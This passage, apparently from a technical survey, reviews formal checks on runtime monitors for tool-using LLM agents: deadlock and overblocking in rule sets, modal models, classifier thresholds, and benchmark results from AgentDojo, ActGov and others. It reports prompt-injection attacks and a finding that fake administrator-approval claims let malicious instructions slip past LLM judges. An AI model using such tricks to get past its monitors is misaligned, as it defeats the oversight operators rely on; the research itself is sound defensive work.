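For the original refund desk, step 1 marks nothing, so the agent can't use any tool. If the consent rule guards only *refund*, as in the first repair, the method marks *lookup*, then *consent*, then *refund*.

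The shortcut becomes unreliable when permissions can run out. In this monitor, each attempt to change something uses up the customer's confirmation, even if the attempt fails. The retail rulebook also allows only one modification per order. If a customer wants to change both the items in an order and its delivery address, an agent that changes the items first can no longer change the address. The shortcut marks both tools, because each is usable at some point. A nonblocking check, with "both changes made" as the finished state, would report that the agent can get stuck halfway. Yu and colleagues saw agents lose the address change this way both with and without the monitor, so the problem comes from the rulebook.

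The compiler compares rules with each other only to find requirements for the same tool that cannot both be met. For example, one rule may allow the agent to use a tool only if an order is pending, while another allows it only if the same order has been delivered. The monitor then removes that tool from both rules. This prevents the deadlock, but the tool loses both protections, even though one of them may have been correct.

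### Rules that work but block the wrong calls

A rule can pass all these checks and still mean something different from the policy. In a trial on a telecom rulebook, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The language model produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue. A monitor enforcing that rule blocks every payment request the policy permits, so no request can satisfy both.

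An SMT solver would find this contradiction immediately if it had both guards, but the compiler has only its own translation, which contains the error. Yu and colleagues therefore look for such errors by replay. They take recordings of an agent that worked without a monitor, keep the runs in which it completed its task, and count how many calls in those runs each rule would have refused. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. When the compiler attached the same condition to a tool that resumes a phone line, it refused none of 44 calls, so the mistake was to attach it to payment requests. About half of the successful runs contained a payment request, so the rule would have disrupted many of them.

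A successful run can contain calls that the policy forbids, so some of the 49 requests may not have been legitimate. The replay also continues with the recording after each refusal, whereas a live agent would react to the refusal. The compiler flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of the calls to a tool. That threshold catches the telecom rule, but no one has tested it on any other known defect.

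No airline or retail rule reached the 90% threshold. The highest refusal rates were 5 of 6 flight bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes. In most of these refusals, the agent had made a second change on a single confirmation. But some of the refused flight changes point to a real error that stayed under the threshold. The policy forbids modifying basic economy flights, and the compiler attached this rule to the tool that modifies flights. The agent also uses that tool to change the cabin, which the policy permits even in basic economy. This rule caused 15 of 43 sampled refusals from the airline replay, and all 15 were attempts to change only the cabin. Yu and colleagues confirmed that at least four were false refusals.

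A hand-written reference set of airline rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it. A product search has the same limitation. It finds only conflicts between the two models it receives, so it misses any misreading they share.

Rules can also block far too much even when they are translated correctly. Yu and colleagues wrote policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. For its workplace-chat tasks, the rules mostly let the agent act only on channels, people and links that the user has named. With no attack present, the agent completed 90.5% of these tasks without the rules and 14.3% with them. Many tasks ask the agent to follow a link or message a channel that it must first find by reading, and the rules can't distinguish this from an attack. A deadlock test would miss this problem, as it missed the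 endless lookups, because the agent can still read messages.

### Three other kinds of check

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write rules in Datalog, a database query language in which definitions can refer to themselves. Their monitor, FORGE, records which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced each action. A rule can block an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it, through any number of steps. Before deployment, an operator can look for contradictions between allow and deny rules, redundant rules, and the conditions under which the monitor would block a given action. Palumbo and colleagues caution that these analyses are not always complete for recursive rules.

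Each of these analyses covers a single decision, given the facts recorded so far. One example rule denies a protected call unless someone has approved it. An analysis of that rule would show that the call can go through once an approval exists, but not whether the agent can ever get one. If another rule blocked approval requests until after the call, each rule would look reasonable on its own, but the agent could never make the call. Palumbo and colleagues ran trials to measure whether agents can still finish their tasks. On AgentDojo without attacks, an agent completed 62.5% of its tasks under one FORGE policy, compared with 83.7% without FORGE.

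Cedar rules are easier to analyse than recursive Datalog. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model to translate an agent's instructions into Cedar. Cedar's tools then check for conflicting rules and rules that have no effect, while another language model checks whether the translation matches the text. If either check finds a fault, the first model redoes the translation. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, and the paper leaves rules about the order of actions to future work, so the pipeline doesn't test for deadlocks that develop over several steps.

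They tried the pipeline on an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records, and replayed recorded runs through the resulting rules. In one set of ordinary tasks, 86 runs included an attempt to write to a record, and the rules blocked 85 of them. The agent in those runs already had hand-coded guardrails for 23 of the 88 rules, and Mondl and colleagues take the high block rate as a sign that their translation covers more of the policy than those guardrails do. It could also mean that the rules leave the agent almost no way to write anything, though the one run that got through shows that they permit some write. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. An agent working under these rules might comply and carry on, but replaying recorded runs can't test this, and the study did not measure task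 completion.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves claims about traces of any length. Its monitor runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system, works out which data the command read, changed or sent, and keeps the result only if the policy permits it. The operator describes a bad state, such as one in which secret data has entered the agent's context. A language model then writes either a proof that no permitted trace reaches that state or an example of one that does, and Lean checks it. The proofs use induction to show that a suitable condition holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves it.

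Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees of this kind for a policy with 24 rules. As safety properties, the guarantees only rule out bad states, so a policy that blocked every action would satisfy all seven. The proofs therefore can't reveal excessive blocking. To look for it, they replayed 1,590 harmless runs, and the monitor blocked something in 74. In 17 of the 74, the agent had opened secret or sensitive files, for example through a broad text search. The monitor treated those files as read and blocked the agent's later actions. In their model, no action lowers the secrecy label on the agent's context, so one careless search can restrict the agent for the rest of the run.

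The same method could test whether the agent can finish its task, by checking whether it can reach a finished state instead of a bad one. An example trace would show one way to complete the task, and a proof would show that no way exists. The model would first have to record progress on the task, because the existing one records only security labels and privileges.

### Plans as witnesses

A verified plan answers the question about completion more directly. In He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, the agent writes a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small automaton with tool calls on its transitions and conditions at its branches. Dafny, a program verifier, then checks that

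- every call meets the tool's requirements,
- the plan can always continue until it reaches an end state, and
- every trace of the plan obeys the policy.

For the second check, let Σ(*s*) describe all the data the plan might hold in state *s*, and let *g*₁, ..., *g*ₙ be the conditions on the transitions out of *s*. The verifier has to prove

Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*₁ ∨ ... ∨ *g*ₙ,

which means that at least one transition is always open. Suppose a plan cancels a reservation if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and declines otherwise. The two branches cover every case, so the plan can't get stuck there. He and colleagues use such a plan as an example of one that passes this check but fails the check against the policy, because the agent never verifies that the customer hasn't already flown.

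A verified plan that can reach a successful end gives the operator a witness, which is a trace that the policy permits and that completes the task, as long as the tools behave as described. But a plan may also end in a "halting" state, where the agent declines the request, so a plan that always declined could pass all three checks. Similarly, a refund desk that hands every case to a human is nonblocking if a handover counts as finished. The operator therefore has to confirm separately that the successful end is reachable. The formula above also allows an endless loop, since a loop always has an open transition.

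On the τ²-bench airline tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini, the planner produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts when it had a library of ready-made plans for common procedures and could revise each plan up to eight times. Without the library, it succeeded in 38 of 60. The three failures with the library were mostly syntax errors, so they don't suggest that the policy made those tasks impossible. A plan may exist even when the planner fails to find one. The agent can also fail to complete a task that has a verified plan. In the main experiment, the same model completed 60% of the airline tasks.

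| Work | Question its check answers | Tests for deadlock? | Tests for task completion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Can the agent lift each rule's block, and how many calls in successful runs would the rule refuse? | within one rule | no, though replay gives some evidence |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Do rules contradict or duplicate each other, and when is an action blocked? | no | only in trials |
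| Mondl and colleagues | Do rules conflict or have no effect on a single request? | no | no |
| Sistla and colleagues | Can any permitted trace reach a bad state? | no | no |
| He and colleagues | Does this plan obey the policy and always have a next step? | within the plan | yes, if the successful end is reachable |

None of these static checks searches the product of a monitor and a separately written agent policy. An operator could combine the methods by first asking for a verified plan for each common task, which shows that the task is possible. The operator could then search the product for dead ends that an agent could enter by leaving the plan.

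## What a verified model says about a deployed system

A search of the product proves facts about two automata that somebody wrote to represent the deployed system, which consists of tools, rules, classifiers and a language model. Whether a result holds for the deployed system depends on where the automata differ from it.

### Which way the model errs

An over-approximation includes every trace of the real system and possibly others. A modeller produces one by dropping a condition, for example by ignoring that the monitor is stricter with flagged accounts. An under-approximation includes only traces of the real system, but possibly not all of them. A modeller produces one by leaving out possibilities, such as cases with more than 20 items.

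If the models of the monitor and the agent policy are both over-approximations, their product contains every trace that the real pair shares. A proof that no shared trace contains a refund therefore holds for the real pair. But if the search finds a refund, the trace may be spurious, because the real monitor might block one of its steps. With two under-approximations, any shared trace is real, but the real pair may share traces that the search doesn't find. If one model is an over-approximation and the other an under-approximation, neither a proof that no shared trace exists nor a trace found by the search is guaranteed to hold for the real pair.

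Inclusion does need such a mixture. To prove that the real monitor never blocks an agent that follows its policy, the modeller over-approximates the agent policy with a model A′ and under-approximates the monitor with a model M′. If the check succeeds on the models, then

L(A) ⊆ L(A′) ⊆ L(M′) ⊆ L(M).

To be sure that a counterexample is real, the modeller has to choose the opposite directions.

Proving that either kind of model is free of deadlock does not prove that the deployed system is. *Algorithms for Synthesizing Priorities in Component-based Systems* (2011) illustrates this with two small components. The dead-end refund desk is another example. The agent can pay at once, but after *lookup* the monitor permits only *consent* and the agent policy permits only *refund*, so they permit no action together.

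| Version of the desk | *lookup* permitted at the start | Monitor permits after *lookup* | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real desk | yes | consent | yes |
| Over-approximation without the consent rule | yes | consent, refund | no |
| Under-approximation without *lookup* | no | – | no |

The over-approximation hides the deadlock by adding a step out of the deadlocked state, and the under-approximation hides it by removing the step that leads there. Modelling errors, such as a forgotten permission, can also create deadlocks that the real desk doesn't have.

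The same asymmetry appears in larger models. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) simplifies Petri nets by removing the data their tokens carry. The simplified net can lack deadlocks that the original has. A proof on the simplified net that nothing bad happens on any run is still valid for the original, but the missing deadlocks can cause problems for other properties.

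### Keeping both bounds in one model

Larsen and Thomsen introduced modal transition systems, which contain both an over-approximation and an under-approximation of a system's behavior. Every transition in the model is a "may" transition, and some are also "must" transitions. As *Refinement Modal Logic* (2012) explains, every real system that implements the model has all the must transitions but can lack some of the others.

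A modeller who learns more about the system can refine the model by removing may transitions or turning them into must transitions, according to *On the specification of modal systems* (2024). More exactly, a state *r* refines a state *s* if

- for every must transition from *s* on an action *a*, *r* has a must transition on *a* to a state that refines the one *s* leads to, and
- for every may transition from *r* on *a*, *s* has a may transition on *a* to a state that the one *r* leads to refines.

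A program builds the product of two such models by labeling a joint transition "must" if it is a must transition in both models, and "may" if it is at least a may transition in both. The search for deadlocks then has three possible outcomes.

- If every unfinished joint state that may transitions can reach has a must transition, the real pair has no deadlock.
- If must transitions lead to an unfinished joint state with no may transitions, the real pair has a deadlock.
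- Otherwise the model is too vague to decide, and the modeller has to find out more about the uncertain transitions.

This holds because the real pair can reach only joint states that the may transitions reach, and it has every must transition there. The check for nonblocking works the same way, except that each of those joint states needs a path of must transitions to a finished state.

Suppose the modeller of the dead-end desk knows that the monitor permits *refund* after *lookup* for some accounts but not for others. The plain over-approximation permits the refund, so the check finds no deadlock. In the modal version, the refund is a may transition and the joint state after *lookup* has no must transition, so the program correctly reports that the result is inconclusive.

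*Refinement for Transition Systems with Responses* (2012) drops the requirement that every must transition is also a may transition. A state can then require an action that it doesn't currently allow, and a state that requires something but allows nothing counts as deadlocked. This fits the case of an agent whose policy requires it to freeze an account while the monitor blocks *freeze*.

Modal models help only if their bounds are correct. If a deployed system's monitor sometimes blocks a must transition, which can happen in several ways, the proof doesn't hold for that system.

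### Conditions that a classifier has to judge

Some rules depend on what a text means, such as whether a message contains secret data. Applying them requires a classifier, often another language model, which makes mistakes. A proof about the monitor covers the classifier's labels, not the messages themselves. Even if the monitor provably blocks every message labelled "secret", a message containing secret data can still get through if the classifier labels it harmless.

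The modeller can treat both of the classifier's verdicts as possible in the product of the monitor and the policy. An action whose permission depends on the classifier then becomes a may transition, which the deployed system might or might not allow. To prove that the agent can't get stuck, the modeller has to show that every joint state with such a transition also has an action that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as handing the case to a human.

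Monitors usually convert a classifier's probability into a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how this loses information. In their example, a policy forbids the agent from sending an outside service anything based on messages that refer to a particular company. The classifier gives one message a probability of 0.45 of referring to the company and another a probability of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5 for each message, the monitor treats both as harmless and permits a call based on both. But the chance that at least one message refers to the company is about 0.59 if the two probabilities are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

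The monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that the whole run breaks the policy, however the individual errors are correlated. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts, so the monitor solves a smaller optimisation problem whose answer is never too low. If this bound is under the operator's limit, the true risk is too. But the monitor can block a harmless call if the bound overestimates the risk.

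The calculation requires error rates for the tools and classifiers. An engineer can run a tool on examples with known answers and use the number of failures to calculate an upper bound on its error rate. A tool with no failures in 100 examples has an error rate of at most about 3%, at 95% confidence.

This works only if the examples resemble what the tool will encounter in use, and attackers have a strong incentive to make the two differ. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't affect the failure rates. They suggest that an operator could justify this assumption by giving the classifier only trusted inputs or by training it to resist tampering, but they don't test either approach.

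Ray tested one form of tampering by adding a short claim of administrator approval to 35 malicious instructions and giving them to 11 language models that acted as judges, with a fixed threshold. For eight of the judges, the share of malicious instructions they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The results for the other three were inconclusive. This attack does not affect rules about spending caps or authentication if the monitor reads the amounts and logins directly, so it makes sense to use classifiers only where the monitor cannot read such data.

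### Events that the trace does not record

A rule about earlier actions can be checked only against a trace that records those actions. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined whether the recorded runs in existing security benchmarks contain enough history to check such rules. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data out. They then used an existing monitoring program to check the rules against recordings from AgentDojo and from STAC, a benchmark of attacks that spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking tool calls.

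On AgentDojo runs with the model GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the runs without an attack (36 of 123). Kekatos and colleagues trace the false alarms to the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks do. Neither benchmark records timestamps, so nobody can use them to test a rule such as "only with an approval from the last hour".

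Without approvals, "no payment before an approval" means the same as "no payment". The rules therefore flag every risky type of action, and a list of keywords would do just as well. The effect is strongest in the banking tasks, where the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The rates depend on how the program sorts tools into risky types. Across four ways of sorting them, the rules flagged between 26.0% and 43.9% of harmless AgentDojo runs.

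If the modeller includes *approve* in the alphabet, a product search finds a trace in which the agent gets approval and pays. But if the deployed software never records an approval, the real monitor blocks every payment, and the search misses this problem.

Adding an approval field to the log isn't always enough. In AgentDojo, the agent works alone after the user's only message, so the user has no chance to approve anything. Conversations in τ-bench average about seven user messages, and Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. But the permission is a sentence in a chat, so recognising it again requires a classifier that can make mistakes.

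Rules about history become more precise when the recordings contain the necessary data. One rule flags a bank transfer only if the recipient hasn't appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with the rule that flags all transfers without approval, it reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The log must also be trustworthy, since an attacker who can write to it might make a stranger look like a known recipient.

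As a remedy, Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the data, the approval that covers the action, and the state of the system before and after it. The software that runs an agent has this information when it makes the call, so recording it adds little overhead.

Even a complete log covers only actions that pass through the monitor, so *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has to assume that its monitor checks every action before it can affect the outside world.

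### What the model does with its permissions

Even a perfect model of the permissions does not predict which permitted action a language model will choose. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) partly address this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* by including the language model's actual choices in the automaton.

The method needs a mathematical description of the environment, with a finite number of states and a probability for each outcome of an action.

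1. Write the current state as a prompt and ask the language model what to do.
2. Convert the answer into an action, or use a default action if the answer makes no sense.
3. Add every state that the environment can move to after this action, with its probability.
4. Repeat this for each new state until no more appear.
5. Use a program called Storm to calculate the exact probability of reaching a bad state.

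The language model must always give the same answer to the same prompt, so Gross and colleagues fix the seed of its random number generator. It must also be memoryless, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state.

In one environment used to test five small open models, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it. It moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Four of the models had a probability between 0.96 and 0.98 of eventually falling into a hole, compared with 0.18 for an agent trained specifically for this task.

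The fifth model, Mistral, had a probability of zero, the best result by the safety measure alone. But it could reach only four cells, and the goal is six moves from the start, so it could never get there. On this grid, the only way to stay within four cells without any risk is to answer "up" every time, which keeps the agent sliding back and forth along the top row.

The same method could work on the refund desk. A program would query the language model for its choice in each joint state and check whether those choices ever lead to a refund. But a real agent reads the whole conversation, and two customers rarely say the same things, so counting every different conversation as a separate state would give far too many states to check. The largest model that Gross and colleagues checked had 691 states, and one of their runs exceeded its five-hour limit because the language model was slow to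 answer. The language models they tested had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the poor results are weak evidence of how current frontier models would perform.

### How blocking changes what the agent does next

Recordings of an agent without a monitor are a poor guide to how it behaves with one. When a monitor blocks a call, the language model reads the refusal before its next step. The agent may then repeat the call, look for another route, give up, or turn to something else on the page, including an attacker's instructions. The product of the monitor and policy models does not capture this effect, because a blocked proposal leaves the joint state unchanged.

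Ray proves that recordings made without a monitor can't show how often a monitor would have to intervene, even when the classifier's error rates are known. He describes two systems that behave identically until an action is blocked, so no amount of data from unblocked runs can distinguish them. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new forbidden action, so the monitor has to intervene once in the first system and twice in the second. Ray's result limits what anyone can conclude from replaying old runs, as Kekatos and colleagues did with theirs.

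Ray also ran an agent, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 949 AgentDojo episodes that contained attacks, first without a monitor and then with each of two monitors. For both monitors, another language model scored every proposed call, and the monitor blocked the calls with high scores.

| Monitor | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
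| Light (7B judge, high threshold) | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Heavy (3B judge, lower threshold) | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The heavy monitor stopped most attacks by blocking more than three quarters of everything the agent tried to do. The drawback is clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded with or without the monitor, but it blocked 85% of calls and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The light monitor's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the different kinds of task.

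Another of Ray's tests suggests why the heavy monitor blocked so much. He gave judges pairs of identical calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from the output of a tool. A 3-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised call the higher score in only 56.1% of pairs, not much better than chance, while a 7-billion-parameter judge managed 96.7%. A judge that can hardly tell who gave an instruction can stop attacks only by blocking a lot of legitimate work too. (The better judge did little against attacks in the light monitor, though, so a good score on this test doesn't guarantee a good monitor.)

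In a separate rerun, Ray compared 389 pairs of episodes with the same task and attack. In 34 pairs, the attack succeeded only without the heavy monitor, and in 5 it succeeded only with the monitor. With the light monitor, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a monitor to a change in how the agent behaved after a block.

Some of the 5 and 22 new attacks may be due to chance. On these tasks, the agent without a monitor fell for 45 attacks in the original experiment and 38 in the rerun, although nothing had changed. Running the agent twice without a monitor and counting the differences would show how many of the new attacks are due to randomness. Still, with the light monitor, 22 new attacks succeeded and 29 were prevented, which is a good reason to test with the monitor switched on.

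An operator who wants to compare monitors has to rerun the agent with each one or model how the agent responds to a block. Ray models these responses in a small artificial example where an agent has two steps and may retry. Under the same risk limit, the best monitor that remembers the whole history has an average cost of 0.551, compared with 1.137 for the best monitor with a fixed threshold. Such a model requires the probability of each response, which nobody has measured for a real agent.

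### Permitted, useful and safe

A permitted call doesn't necessarily bring the user's task closer to completion or avoid harm, and a call that does both isn't necessarily permitted.

| Call | Permitted | Useful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the same record for the hundredth time | yes | no | yes |
| Refunding a fraudster, within the cap and with all steps in order | yes | no | no |
| Changing the cabin of a basic economy flight under the misread airline rule | no | yes | yes |

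Deadlock checks cover only what is permitted. A nonblocking check gives some evidence of usefulness, provided that the customer got what they came for in the states marked as finished. Neither check shows that an action is safe, because an automaton represents only the harms that somebody wrote into its rules.

Checks for safety have the opposite weakness, because rules that permit nothing would pass them. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to draft rules for their monitor, ActGov, and an SMT solver to look for any combination of facts in which the rules would permit something forbidden. ActGov deploys a set of rules only when the solver finds none. When three language models each drafted rules, no set let more than 0.7% of attacks succeed on the benchmark AgentDyn, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed ranged from 28.3% to 53.3%, depending on which model drafted the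 rules.

### Tools and models that change after the check

A proof applies to the system as it was when the modeller wrote the automata. If a software update adds a tool or a new option to an existing one, the real system gains traces that the model lacks. The model is then no longer an over-approximation, and a proof that something can't happen may no longer hold for the real system. If an update removes a tool, proofs that something can't happen stay valid, but a trace that completed a task may no longer exist, and the agent may get stuck where it used to have a way out.

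Rerunning the product search after each update takes little compute for rule sets of the usual size, but noticing the update is harder. An operator can store the tool descriptions that the modeller used and have the monitor reject any call that doesn't match them. This keeps the model's upper bound valid but can cause new deadlocks, which the operator will hear about from customers.

Replacing the language model doesn't affect the product, because it contains only permissions. The replacement does affect everything measured about the agent's behaviour. The probabilities that Gross and colleagues calculated hold for one language model with one prompt and one seed. The attack rates in Ray's experiments apply to one combination of agent and judge.

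The experiments on ActGov give some idea of how verified rules perform on unfamiliar tasks. On AgentDyn, an agent without a monitor completed 76.7% of ordinary tasks, and 8.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With rules that ActGov had developed on other examples from the same benchmark, the agent completed 60.0% of tasks, and 0.7% of attacks succeeded. With rules developed on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of tasks. Applying rules developed on AgentDyn to AgentDojo reduced task completion from 75.5% to 22.4%, again with no successful attacks.

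This change is bigger than a typical software update, so an update would probably cause a smaller loss. But it does show that these rules fail by blocking the agent's actions. An operator who watched only for successful attacks would see no problem while the agent did almost nothing.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The gap between a model and the world is also central to a wider argument about how to make AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a research programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Ray regards today's rule-based monitors for agents as examples of this programme.

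Andrew Dickson argues against relying on such proofs in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He points out that proofs require a complete set of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't provide for the messy situations in which a dangerous AI would act. Even with complete rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the world's initial state. He is therefore very sceptical that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

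Dalrymple and colleagues already give part of an answer in their proposal. They ask for a guarantee relative to a world model, not certainty about the world, and they want the model to represent its own uncertainty. The guarantee can also be a bound on a probability. The model can be incomplete if it is an over-approximation, meaning it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, because a proof that covers all of those possibilities also covers the real ones.

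But to be sure of including everything that might follow from releasing a new chemical, a model may have to allow for a disaster after almost every action. Only a system that does nothing would then pass the check. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can build world models that are broad enough to include what actually happens but narrow enough to let a useful system pass, and neither side can settle that by argument alone.

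Dickson's objection has much less force for rules about tool calls. Software determines which calls exist and what the monitor does with them, so a modeller can get the over-approximation right. The objection is stronger when a rule mentions something outside the software, such as whether an email will harm its recipient.

Ray's work on classifiers shows how restrictive a probabilistic guarantee can be, even in a modest setting. His method sets a judge's threshold so that, on average, the judge misses no more than a chosen share *δ* of violations. It sorts the scores of *n* known violations and uses the one at position (*n* + 1)*δ*, rounded down, as the threshold. If that position is zero, the monitor has to block everything.

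Ray applied this to 23 judges with 35 examples of violations, half of them used to set the threshold. With *δ* at 5%, the monitor blocked everything, whichever judge it used. The cause was more the number of examples than the judges, since 18 examples give a position of 0.95, which rounds down to zero. With *δ* at 10%, one judge produced a usable threshold, but the monitor still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

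A 5% limit on a single action requires at least 19 example violations. For a 5% limit over a run of ten actions, the simplest version of the method divides the limit by ten, which raises the minimum to 199. An operator can collect that many, but the guarantee also assumes that future violations will resemble the collected ones. An attacker can break that assumption with a single sentence, as the false claims of administrator approval showed.
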